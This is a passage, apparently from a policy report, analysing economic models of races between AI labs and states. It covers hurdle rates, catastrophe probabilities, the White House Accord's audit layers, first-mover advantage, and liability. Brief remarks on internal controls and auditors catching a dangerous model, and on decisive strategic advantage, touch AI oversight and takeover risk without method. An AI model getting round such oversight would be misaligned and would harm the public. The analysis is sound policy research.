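When *N* is 3, *κ* is 0.075 and *π* is 0.5, the racing hurdle of 8.25 percent a month consists of 0.25 percentage points for discounting, 0.5 for the hazard externality and 7.5 for the contest. The table also includes a fourth case, in which labs still compete for the prize but each counts the whole hazard its research adds.

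| Case | Hurdle, per month | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest, but no externality | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Externality, but no contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Labs that devote only 0.06 percent of their computing power to research still finish, because Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months. Over 69 months it grows by a factor of about 2,900, so 0.06 percent of the final amount is more than a lab's entire stock at the start. If chip supplies grew more slowly, labs devoting the same share would take much longer to finish.

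A more modest rule that delayed arrival by at most 12 months would set the research share at 7.7 percent and leave a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

### Why the contest's share is 91, 39 or 65 percent

Risk is 69 percentage points higher in the race than under the common rule. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap. Removing the externality first lowers it from 75 to 33 percent, and removing the contest after that closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap.

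The order in which the two causes are removed matters because their effects multiply. A racing lab's hurdle is its private gain from a month's lead, multiplied by three because the lab counts only a third of the hazard. The contest raises that private gain 11-fold, from 0.25 to 2.75 percent. Together, the two causes make the racing hurdle 33 times as high as the hurdle under the common rule. Either cause looks more important when it is removed first, because removing it also removes its effect on the other.

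Gan repeats the exercise for a full-speed risk of 25 percent, still assuming that racing labs put half of their computing power into research.

| | Full-speed risk 75% | Full-speed risk 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without the contest | 12% | 10% |
| Risk without the externality | 33% | 8% |
| Risk under a common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Contest's share of the gap, removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's share, removed second | 39% | 20% |
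| Average | 65% | 44% |

When the danger is lower, a month of delay prevents less harm, so a smaller prize is enough to explain why labs refuse to wait. The contest now makes the private gain only 2.3 times as large, while the externality still triples the hurdle. On average, uncounted risk then explains more of the gap than the prize does.

### A contest fitted to the speed

Gan infers how much a head start is worth to an AI lab rather than measuring it. He assumes that racing labs spend 50 percent of their computing power on research, works out how high their hurdle must be, and sets *κ* to account for whatever discounting and the externality leave unexplained. This implies that a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds by 2.5 if the risk is 75 percent, but by only about 1.12 if the risk is 25 percent, even though the market is the same. His estimate of the contest's effect therefore includes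 every motive for speed that he leaves out of the model.

One such motive is doubt about the danger. If labs believe that the full-speed risk is below about 11.8 percent, discounting and the externality push them past a 50 percent research share even without a prize. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median risks of 5 to 10 percent. He argues that estimates for a rapid takeoff should be higher than these general ones, but the labs' behaviour depends on what they believe.

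Impatience could also make the labs race. A discount rate of 3 percent a year is low for a company. At 33 percent a year, the labs would race just as fast without a contest. A common rule with the same discount rate would have a hurdle of 2.75 percent, so it would stop at a research share of 3.1 percent and leave a risk of 33 percent instead of 6 percent. The large benefit of the common rule therefore depends on the labs being patient as well as cooperating.

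The main risk figures are also judgments rather than measurements. Gan takes the 18 months, the 75 percent and the three companies from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The proposals give these figures "for the sake of example". Gan also uses their estimate that a regime of outside risk assessments would cut the risk to 40 percent to set how quickly safety knowledge grows in his model.

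*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026), a companion paper, cites one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, which show at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power going to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan's racing labs put 55 percent there, so 50 percent for research may be too low. A higher figure hardly changes the split between causes. With a racing share of 75 percent, removing the contest first closes 92 percent of the gap instead of 91.

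The length of the takeoff matters more. At 36 months, the main results hold. Below about 13 months, no value of *κ* makes 50 percent an equilibrium, because the danger is so concentrated in time that moving through it faster avoids a lot of exposure. With *κ* at 0.075 and a 12-month takeoff, labs put 95 percent into research, the most the model allows. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for the takeoff run from 9 to 18 months, so the fit fails for the part of that range below about 13 months.

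If the common rule also counted outside losses nine times as large as the labs' combined stake, its hurdle would fall from 0.25 to 0.025 percent a month, and the labs would have to wait longer for smaller gains in safety. Counting the benefits of earlier AI to consumers would favor going faster. Gan leaves out both the outside losses and the consumer benefits, so the 6 percent risk under his common rule suits three companies and may be far more than the public would accept.

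### More labs, a sharper contest and a larger prize

The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the rest of the original calibration.

| Assumption | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs (baseline) | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Head start matters half as much | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
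| Head start matters twice as much | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Prize is 25% of industry value | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Prize is 75% of industry value | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Halving the prize's share of industry value has the same effect as halving *κ*, because the hurdle depends only on the product of the two. A policy that made it easy for customers to switch to a later model could therefore slow the race as much as one that shared out the prize.

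With more labs, each lab takes into account a smaller fraction of the hazard and has more rivals to take the prize from. The hurdle rises from 5.0 percent a month with two labs to 8.3 percent with three and 10.6 percent with four. Each new lab here brings its own chips, unlike the firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model.

For this comparison, Gan assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given speed does not depend on the number of labs. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, an extra rival can make the others slow down, because the part of the hurdle that comes from the contest is largest with three labs. Total risk still rises with each added lab, up to five, the most he tested.

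A research share of 95 percent leaves nothing for customers. Labs in the model can do this because their payoffs don't include revenue during the takeoff. Real companies need that revenue to pay for their chips, so the model probably exaggerates how far a stronger contest would push them.

### One careful lab among three

If one lab cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, as the common rule would require, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. That is 27 percent of the reduction the labs would achieve if all three followed the rule. A milder cut by one lab achieves a similar fraction of the joint reduction. If one lab cuts its share to 10 percent, the risk falls to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three do.

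Most of the fall in risk comes from the careful lab itself. Even if its rivals didn't react, the risk would fall to about 61 percent. The rivals slow a little because the careful lab has almost no chance of winning, which gives each of them a nearly even chance. Each therefore has more to lose in a catastrophe, and another month's lead adds only about 2.25 percent to its stake instead of 2.5 percent.

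With *B* at 100 and the prize at 300, Gan's formula gives roughly these payoffs.

| What the labs do | One lab | Each of the other two |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 48 | 48 |
| One adopts the common-rule share, the others adjust | 38 | 101 |
| All three follow the common rule | 158 | 158 |
| One races at 50%, the others keep to the rule | 224 | 54 |

The careful lab loses about a fifth of its payoff and more than doubles the payoffs of its rivals. A lab that breaks the common rule while the others keep to it gains more than 40 percent. The labs are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, and Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to follow the common rule would not hold.

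His labs choose only once, however, so they cannot sustain restraint by responding to each other, as Fudenberg and Koh's firms can.

Small acts of restraint can lead rivals to speed up. Near a tie with *N* labs, rivals slow down in response only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times *B*, which is three times *B* for three labs. Gan's baseline is exactly at this threshold, so rivals at first do not react. With a smaller prize, they would speed up.

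### Making every lab spend more on safety

A government could require more safety research without regulating speed. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the risk in the race falls from 75 to 54 percent. This reduces the risk more than one lab does by almost stopping its research. But a common rule with the same safety share would lower the risk to 4 percent.

Labs offset part of the improvement by racing faster. As safety knowledge grows, a month of delay prevents less harm, so they raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent. They also speed up if safety research becomes 25 percent more productive, and the risk ends at 66 percent instead of the 63 percent it would reach at an unchanged speed. This is a milder form of the risk compensation in Stafford and colleagues' model.

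With 25 percent for safety and 75 percent for research, the labs again have nothing left for customers. The AI Futures Project would prevent this with two minimums, such as 70 percent of computing power for outside customers and 25 percent for safety, which leaves 5 percent for capability research. Of the two, the minimum for customers limits speed. In Gan's model, if every lab puts 5 percent into research, the risk is 40 percent even when the safety share stays at 5 percent.

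An auditor would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, since much work contributes to both. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests that labs publish the code and results of their safety work, with limited exceptions. A lab that used computing power meant for safety research to improve its models would then pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors.

### Publishing every finding

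Gan applies the same logic to all capability research. If every lab published each finding immediately, all of them would work from the same frontier. This would remove the contest, because no lab could get ahead and each would have a one-in-three chance of the prize whatever it did.

It also removes the externality. One lab's extra research now brings everyone's arrival forward, and raises the shared hazard, by a third as much as if all three labs had sped up. Because the benefit and the risk shrink in the same proportion, the lab weighs them as it would under the common rule. The hurdle falls to *r*, and average research falls to 0.06 percent. Ending only the contest would leave average research at 0.33 percent.

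By contrast, when information is public in *Racing to the Precipice*, teams know how far ahead their rivals are but cannot use what those rivals have built.

In practice, publication would fall short of the ideal. A lab that publishes after a delay keeps its head start for that long, so labs still have some reason to compete for the lead. Private research outside the shared frontier gives them another reason to speed up. Publication would also have to be enforced, because a lab gains by reading its rivals' findings while hiding its own. Finally, the model keeps the number of labs fixed, although free access to the best methods would make it easier for new ones to enter.

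Another problem is that foreign rivals could read the findings too. The AI Futures Project favours making all AI research public as part of an international agreement but considers it less desirable for the United States to do so alone, though it says this depends on whether Chinese companies would steal the secrets anyway.

### The White House Accord

Gan also applies his model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The one-page document asks each company for four layers of oversight, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*:

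- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results

The Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord establishes no common government-appointed auditor and specifies no single testing method. The Accord also does not limit how fast the companies may develop AI.

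The Accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). They also promised minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have a board committee review compliance by then. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

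In Gan's model, the Accord does not slow the race. Each lab can still choose its research share, and a month's head start is worth as much as before, so the hurdle stays at 8.3 percent. The audits can reduce risk only if they get labs to put more effort into safety or to do safety work better. Gan uses his result for a 25 percent safety share to indicate how far this could go, and at that share the risk is still 54 percent.

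That comparison is only a rough guide to the Accord's effects. The model leaves out monitoring, so it cannot be used to estimate how often an auditor would catch a dangerous AI model before it did harm. Labs in the model also cannot react to what audits reveal about their rivals. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such information can make pacing possible, but the Accord does not require the companies to publish audit results.

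According to the Accord, it may make sense to turn its commitments into law over time. Gan argues that this would make the audits binding but still let each lab set its own speed. Three of the five principles in Amodei's outline for legislation cover risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, much as the Accord does. The other two go further and would limit how fast AI can improve itself and regulate the pace of frontier development as a whole.

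The companies may find it hard to agree on such limits among themselves. The signatories plan to meet regularly to set safety standards, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) warns that even these meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

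## How modellers justify what the first mover gains

The labs in Gan's model race much harder when the prize is half of the industry's value than when it is a quarter, but Gan assumes the figure of one half rather than estimating it.

The other modellers also chose the size of the prize instead of measuring it. The table lists the winner's and loser's payoffs in each model if there is no disaster, and the reason given for the difference.

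| Model | Winner | Loser | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | 1 | 1 minus the teams' enmity | An assumption that the first AI will be very powerful, with two citations |
| Han and colleagues | A prize of 10,000, plus market income | Market income only | A choice of scenario, since a large prize defines their short race |
| Abraham and colleagues | *A* | *B*, from adopting the technology later | Arguments about standards, markets, diplomacy and war, with citations |
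| Tan | Almost all of AGI's value | A share close to zero | A citation of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book |
| Roussel and colleagues | 1 | 1 minus the winner's advantage | A wish to cover both cooperative and hostile races |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Profit that rises with its own capability | Profit that falls as its rival advances | Convenience, because the formula simplifies the analysis |
| Gan | Its business plus the prize | Its business | An assumed prize, and a head start fitted to an assumed speed |

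The models differ widely in how much worse off the loser is than the winner. In Tan's model, the loser gets almost nothing, while in Gan's it keeps a business worth a quarter of what the winner ends up with. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, at the growth rates in the earlier examples, a firm with a year's lead earns only about 9 percent more than its rival, and it loses that advantage if the rival catches up.

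Setting the winner's payoff to 1 only fixes the unit. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the importance of winning depends on enmity, and they try a range of values without estimating any. Han and colleagues built their model because, as they wrote in 2019, data on the AI race were hard to get. The prize in their standard race, spread over its 100 steps, is worth 25 times the market income.

Abraham and colleagues give the most concrete reasons for wanting to be first. The first country to develop AGI could influence technical standards, enter new markets, and gain diplomatic leverage and military strength. They also cite an estimate that AI could be worth $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year worldwide, but this is the technology's value to everyone. Their race depends on *A* − *B*, the difference between coming first and second. That difference would not change if AGI made both countries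 richer by the same amount.

The same shared benefit would make the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model more careful, because a disaster in the model destroys all the benefits AI would have brought. Suppose winning is worth 100, losing 0 and a disaster −100, so that enmity is 0.5. If safe AI brings everyone another 300, whoever builds it, enmity falls to 0.2.

### A lead that grows by itself

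The main argument that the first mover would gain almost everything comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a technological lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. A project might gain such a lead through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design better ones still. The mathematician I. J. Good described this process in 1965. The first project to start it could get far ahead before any other project started.

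Tan relies on this argument to set the follower's share near zero, and contrasts AGI with ordinary patent races, in which the winner only gains market share. Tan also expects AGI to do cognitive work at almost no marginal cost. That is a reason to expect AGI to create great value, but it doesn't imply a single winner, because if two companies could both supply the work at almost no cost, competition would push the price towards zero and customers would get most of the benefit.

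How much a lead is worth depends on how fast technology is moving. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which more than half of the AI experts saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. At ten times the normal pace, a six-month lead would be worth five years of ordinary progress.

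Gan's takeoff model can illustrate how a constant lead in time becomes a growing lead in capability. The table uses his formula for a lab at full speed and adds a rival that follows the same path six months later. The capability scale runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 100 at the end.

| Months since the leader's takeoff began | Leader's capability | Rival's capability |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 0 |
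| 12 | 29 | 10 |
| 15 | 49 | 18 |
| 18 | 100 | 29 |

The gap grows from 10 points to 71, and more than half of that growth comes in the last three months. This pattern depends on Gan's assumption that, with the same computing power, research is ten times as fast at the end of the takeoff as at the beginning. His formula for the prize depends only on the difference in arrival dates, not on the widening gap, so a six-month lead over two evenly matched rivals raises a lab's chance of winning from 33 to just 44 percent.

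The rival in the table still reaches 100, six months late, unless the leader stops it. Bostrom's argument therefore needs a second step, in which the leader turns a temporary lead into a permanent one. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 but did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. A superintelligent AI might give its owner better means of stopping a rival, but faster research alone does not show that it would.

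AI already helps to improve AI, as Amodei stressed when he called for a slowdown. Rendall and colleagues say that coding agents play a crucial role in AI engineering. This is evidence that the whole field can speed up, but not that the leader is extending its lead. A lab that sells its coding agents helps its competitors speed up too. The lead would be more likely to grow if the leading lab kept its best research model to itself.

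A lead might also compound without self-improving AI. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) describes two feedback loops that could cause this. In a "development flywheel", use of a system produces data that its developer can learn from. In a reinvestment loop, the leader's profits pay for infrastructure that others cannot match. But early leads tend to erode as technology spreads and the leader struggles to invest new capital quickly. In the study's simulations, a modest lead either faded or, once feedback passed a critical threshold, grew into extreme dominance.

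A simple calculation (not from the RAND study) shows why there is a threshold. Suppose the leader is 10 percent ahead and imitation closes half of the gap each year. If feedback adds 30 percent of the gap each year, the lead shrinks to about 3 percent after five years. If it adds 70 percent, the lead grows to about 25 percent. After the first year, the two leads would be 8 and 12 percent, which would be hard to tell apart in real data.

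RAND also found that a follower gains much more by acting while the gap is small than by trying to stop a leader that has already pulled away. A follower that waits for clear proof that the lead is compounding may therefore wait too long. That gives governments a reason to react to small leads, including those that would have faded on their own.

### What early entry is worth in today's market

In a 1988 survey, business scholars Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery traced the advantages of entering a market early to technological leadership, control of scarce assets and customers' switching costs. They also listed advantages of entering later, such as being able to copy the pioneer's work.

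In *Three theses on AI value capture* (spring 2026), Garicano and Saa-Requejo argued that AI labs have few ways to keep their customers. A Facebook user who quits leaves friends behind, but a company can switch AI providers by changing a setting in its software, and it keeps the data it used to adapt the old model. They therefore think the industry is probably wrong in its main bet, that whoever has the best model will capture the value.

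Prices support part of this argument. Garicano and Saa-Requejo compare MiniMax M2.5, which they call the most used Chinese model, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. MiniMax charged $1.15 per million output tokens (the chunks of text a model produces), and Anthropic charged $25. M2.5 has open weights, so anyone can download and run it. Garicano and Saa-Requejo think such models limit what the leading labs can charge.

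Yet many customers paid about 22 times as much per token for the more capable model. Anthropic told investors it expected revenue of $10.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up from $4.8 billion in the first. If customers had regarded the cheap model as a close substitute, Anthropic could hardly have grown that fast at those prices. Price per token is an imperfect comparison, though, because one model may need fewer tokens to finish a task or fail less often.

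Anthropic expected an operating profit of about $559 million, or 5 percent of that revenue, and a return to losses later in the year. Such thin profits fit the view that customers and suppliers get most of the value, but they also fit the opposite view, because a company that expects an enormous prize later would accept low profits now.

A lab has to keep spending to stay ahead. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the cost of frontier training runs has multiplied by about 2.4 each year since 2016. Garicano and Saa-Requejo compare the labs' position with that of the British company EMI, which invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s but needed a rescue by 1980 because it had spent its scanner revenue on staying ahead.

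OpenAI was first in the chatbot market with ChatGPT in 2022, but by 2026 Karpf was describing Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, as the company winning the race. This one reversal is evidence that early entry did not settle the chatbot market. It is weaker evidence about a lead in technology that can improve itself, because neither company had such technology in 2022.

There is little direct evidence of how far followers trail. David Bellamy estimated that his institute's model was about six months behind the best, but this is one developer's view of its own work. Garicano and Saa-Requejo think most organisations gain little by moving from a six-month-old model to the newest one. A reader of their essay cited a May 2026 US government evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro to argue that Chinese open models were falling further behind. The reader added that the developers' own test results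 understated the gap.

Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, also expects any lead at the frontier to be temporary, because computing efficiency is improving rapidly and it is difficult to stop others from copying a model. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 reportedly relied on distillation, in which a developer trains a model to imitate another model's outputs. Catching up this way becomes much harder if the leader keeps its most capable system private, because rivals need to use a model to distil it.

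The ease of switching may not last either. It helps customers only while several providers offer models of similar quality. Garicano and Saa-Requejo acknowledge that learning from users could give a lab a durable lead, as it did for Google over Microsoft in search, where more searches improved the results, which attracted more searches. They think this is less likely in AI because business customers usually keep their data and bar labs from training on it. Google also had a much bigger advantage in scale by 2008 than the leading labs have over open-weight developers. They accept that coding may be an exception, and describe self-improving AI as the extreme case of such learning.

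Early entry seems to matter most in the supply of chips. AI processors took 9 percent of the output of TSMC's N3 manufacturing process in 2025, and analysts cited by Garicano and Saa-Requejo expected 60 percent in 2026 and 90 percent in 2027. Nvidia and the largest cloud companies have secured supplies through multi-year contracts, which newcomers could not match quickly. These contracts are the kind of scarce asset Lieberman and Montgomery had in mind, but much of the benefit goes to chip suppliers and cloud companies rather than to the lab with the best model.

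Unequal investment could still keep followers behind. According to the same essay, private AI investment in 2025 was $286 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. Even Meta and xAI, with almost unlimited resources, were struggling to keep up with the frontier. This looks more like RAND's reinvestment loop than a market in which any lead quickly disappears.

### The case for coming second

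Abraham and colleagues say a second-mover advantage is one possibility that could change their results. They cite *The smart second mover* (Garicano and Saa-Requejo, July 2025), which advised Europe to stop chasing the best models and concentrate on using AI well. The United States and Germany were in a somewhat similar position in the nineteenth century, when Britain led the Industrial Revolution. If several companies sell similar models cheaply, the profit may go to manufacturers, drug companies and others that build AI into their work.

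If coming second were better than coming first, *B* would exceed *A* and the racing gain in Abraham and colleagues' model would be negative. Caution would then be the best choice whatever the rival did, even without any risk of catastrophe. But in the model, somebody always develops AGI. If both countries preferred to be second and could stop altogether, each might wait for the other to pay for the breakthrough.

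The country that develops AGI can also profit from using it, so profits from use do not automatically favour the second mover. *B* would be larger than *A* only if the follower gained more from adopting the technology or avoided enough of the cost of inventing it. Abraham and colleagues note that their model combines the gains from development, diffusion and adoption into a single payoff, although the United States may be focusing more on frontier models and China on spreading AI through its economy.

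Adoption is slow even when the technology is ready. Garicano and Saa-Requejo describe an American programme that began in 2009 and spent $27 billion digitising hospital records. More than a decade later, doctors were spending about half their day on those records. They also cite the Stanford AI Index 2026, which found that AI agents accounted for less than 10 percent of activity in nearly all business functions. Such slow adoption suggests that today's leader has little time to exploit a better model before others catch up. AGI might remove the delay, though, if it could reorganise the work by itself.

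A second mover also needs the leader to share or sell its technology. *The smart second mover* uses Europe's hotels, which pay online booking platforms fees of up to 30 percent, as a warning and recommends rules that make it easy to switch AI providers. In their 2026 essay, Garicano and Saa-Requejo went further, proposing that a coalition of middle powers fund an open-weight model one or two steps behind the frontier. One reader asked why Europe should pay to enter a market that they expect to be unprofitable. The essay treats the model as a kind of insurance in case the leaders ration access, use it as a weapon or lock customers in.

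Those dangers matter more in a race between hostile states. A company usually wants to sell its product as widely as possible, but a government might forbid exports of a system that gave it a decisive advantage. The benefits customers get from today's competition are therefore weak evidence that a state that lost the race would get a large share of AGI's benefits.

A follower might catch up without the leader's permission. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on failures of coordination, notes that winner-take-all assumptions could be wrong if several developers succeed at about the same time, or if espionage, independent discovery or proliferation prevents a monopoly. The paper treats cheaper entry differently, predicting that it would make the race more volatile without reducing the value of the final breakthrough. A newcomer may overtake the leader and then be just as hard to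 catch.

### Military advantage and the ability to withstand it

For states, the prize may be military superiority. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that advanced AI could find and destroy an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. A country that could no longer retaliate with nuclear weapons would be at its rival's mercy. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an online essay, discusses strategists who compare the advantage of sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors' advantage over the Aztecs.

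Some doubt that nuclear deterrence would fail. The political scientist James Fearon contributed to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection. According to Rendall and colleagues, he argues that a state could adopt countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. He and other sceptics also point out that a state still has to procure and produce a weapon, however brilliant the design. A leader might therefore need only weeks to discover how to disarm its rival but years to build the equipment, and in that time the rival could steal the design or prepare a defence.

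This objection applies most strongly to physical weapons. An AI lead could produce military effects much sooner through cyberattacks, which do not require new factories. The dispute is partly about which kinds of attack could be decisive, so measuring the gap between two AI models would not resolve it.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends preparing to withstand a rival's lead. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces. It would not try to win the race or limit the speed of AI development. The paper draws on the Cold War, when similar developments helped stabilise the nuclear rivalry between the superpowers.

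In the race models, such a country would be raising its own *B*, because it would lose less by coming second. Unlike a mutual slowdown, this doesn't require it to trust its rival. It might also lower the rival's *A*, if much of what the rival hoped to win was power over that country. Preparations against attack would therefore reduce the incentive to race, but they wouldn't make the technology safer and would do little about a disaster that ruined both sides.

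A company cannot collect most of these military gains for itself. It gains profit, influence and perhaps the favour of its government. Modellers who use the prospect of world domination to justify a winner-take-all race between companies must therefore also argue either that the AI would let the company itself seize power or that its government would pay it for the advantage. Otherwise, commercial evidence about customers switching, rivals copying and prices is a better guide to what a company could win.

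### The prize that developers believe in

A developer's speed depends on the prize it expects. The actual prize determines only whether the race turns out to have been worth running. According to UChicago Harris, the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues starts from the assumption that firms believe being first has enormous value. It is much easier to support the claim that firms believe this than the claim that they are right, because AI labs and their investors are spending hundreds of billions of dollars.

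A mistaken belief on just one side can turn a manageable rivalry into a race. In Abraham and colleagues' model, both countries see the same benefits and risks. Suppose that in their game *A* is 100, the shared cost *c* is 10, and a cautious country wins 20 percent of the time against an accelerating one. If *B* is really 80, racing gains a country only 6, less than the cost, so two well-informed countries could both remain cautious and get 90 each.

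Suppose one of them wrongly believes *B* is 20. It expects a gain of 24 from racing, so it accelerates regardless of what its rival does. The other country knows the true figure but accelerates too, because against an accelerating rival it gets 80 by accelerating and only 74 by staying cautious. Both countries get 80 instead of 90.

Polborn found something similar in a model where a single reckless player endangers everyone. The players may value the prize differently, but in equilibrium they all choose the same level of risk, and whether that level can last depends only on the most reckless player's incentives. One developer that overestimates the prize could therefore determine how much risk its better-informed competitors take.

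Simulated crises suggest that officials' beliefs about the prize would influence their decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a RAND exercise in which participants advised the American president. The participants first learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then an American company announced that it had crossed a threshold it regarded as AGI and asked for government support.

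Participants who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about safety were more willing to give up some advantage over China in return for an understanding with it. Participants had to choose a policy without knowing how large the first-mover advantage would be, and they wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether a lead would last.

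TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes another exercise, with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Both the American and the Chinese team believed that reaching AGI first would bring unimaginable power and wealth. Within an hour, the American team decided to block all chip exports to China. The moderator judged that this made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. Such exercises can show how people reason from a belief about what the winner gains, but not how often real governments would act on that belief.

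Politicians and executives encourage such beliefs when they describe AI as a contest with one winner. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. In September 2026, President Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues quote both to support their observation that a race narrative has taken hold in the United States. They cite work published earlier that year by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others on technology companies' role in it.

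Ó hÉigeartaigh and Stephen Cave warned in 2018 that the language of a race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing yet. *AI race*, a reference entry on an effective altruism forum, likewise says that winner-take-all talk by public figures may be hazardous because it could make cooperation harder and conflict worse.

The stag hunt in the RAND model shows how speeches about the race could discourage caution. In the earlier example with *c* at 30, a country had to be more than 80 percent sure that its rival would be cautious before caution was the better choice. If speeches persuade the country that second place is worth nothing, *B* falls from 20 to 0 in its calculations and the racing gain rises from 24 to 30. It would then need to be completely certain that its rival would be cautious. The speeches may also make the rival seem more likely to accelerate, which would lower the country's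 confidence when it needs more.

It is hard to tell how much such talk has contributed to the race. Companies would have commercial reasons to compete even if no politician mentioned a race, and politicians may speak of one because they see the investment. If a small lead could bring lasting dominance, governments would also have a reason to race without talking about it. The critique is strongest where people present a disputed assumption about the prize as an established fact.

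Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear intent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American government that speeds up for fear of coming second could give China a reason to race.

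## Putting a price on the risk: liability, insurance, taxes and shared prizes

Governments can do little to change how valuable developers think the prize is. They may have more success making developers pay for the risk they create, but the amounts would be enormous.

American policymakers value a life at around $10 million. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, used this figure to calculate that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per head. For 340 million Americans, that comes to $34 trillion, and the loss if they all died would be $3,400 trillion. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had a market value in the low trillions of dollars in mid-2025 (Trout, 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*). A developer that added one percentage point to the chance of everyone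 dying would therefore impose an expected loss on Americans alone of roughly ten times the value of one of these companies.

Jones also compares AI risk with Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4 percent of its output during the pandemic to address a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent, and many experts think the catastrophic risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large. In most of the scenarios he modelled, it was worth spending at least 1 percent of output a year (about $300 billion in a $30 trillion economy) to reduce the risk, even when he gave no weight to future generations. Those figures are the value of safety to the public, but a developer has little reason to spend on that scale unless somebody changes its payoff.

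### Bills that a company cannot pay

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it has too little money to pay the damages it owes. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wrote in Noema that if an AI system killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible insurance. At $10 million a life, a lab worth $1 trillion would lose everything after 100,000 deaths and pay nothing for the other 900,000.

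Nobody could sue after human extinction, and a smaller disaster could also leave the developer unable to pay damages. In the models by Gan and by Fudenberg and Koh, a disaster already destroys the responsible lab's business, so liability for that disaster would not change the lab's payoff. Liability can slow such a race only by making developers pay for accidents they survive.

Liability also restrains poorer labs less, because a lab can't pay more than its assets. Suppose a shortcut brings a lab an expected gain of 10 but adds 1 percentage point to the chance of an accident that causes 10,000 in damage. A lab with assets of 2,000 would expect to pay 20 and would refuse the shortcut, while a lab with assets of 500 would expect to pay 5 and would take it.

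A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) proposes making frontier AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damages that the responsible company cannot pay. More victims would receive compensation, but the careless company would lose no more than it would without joint liability, since it would pay everything it had in either case. The proposal would make the race safer mainly by giving the other companies a reason to monitor the careless one and press for common standards.

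### What the law requires in late 2026

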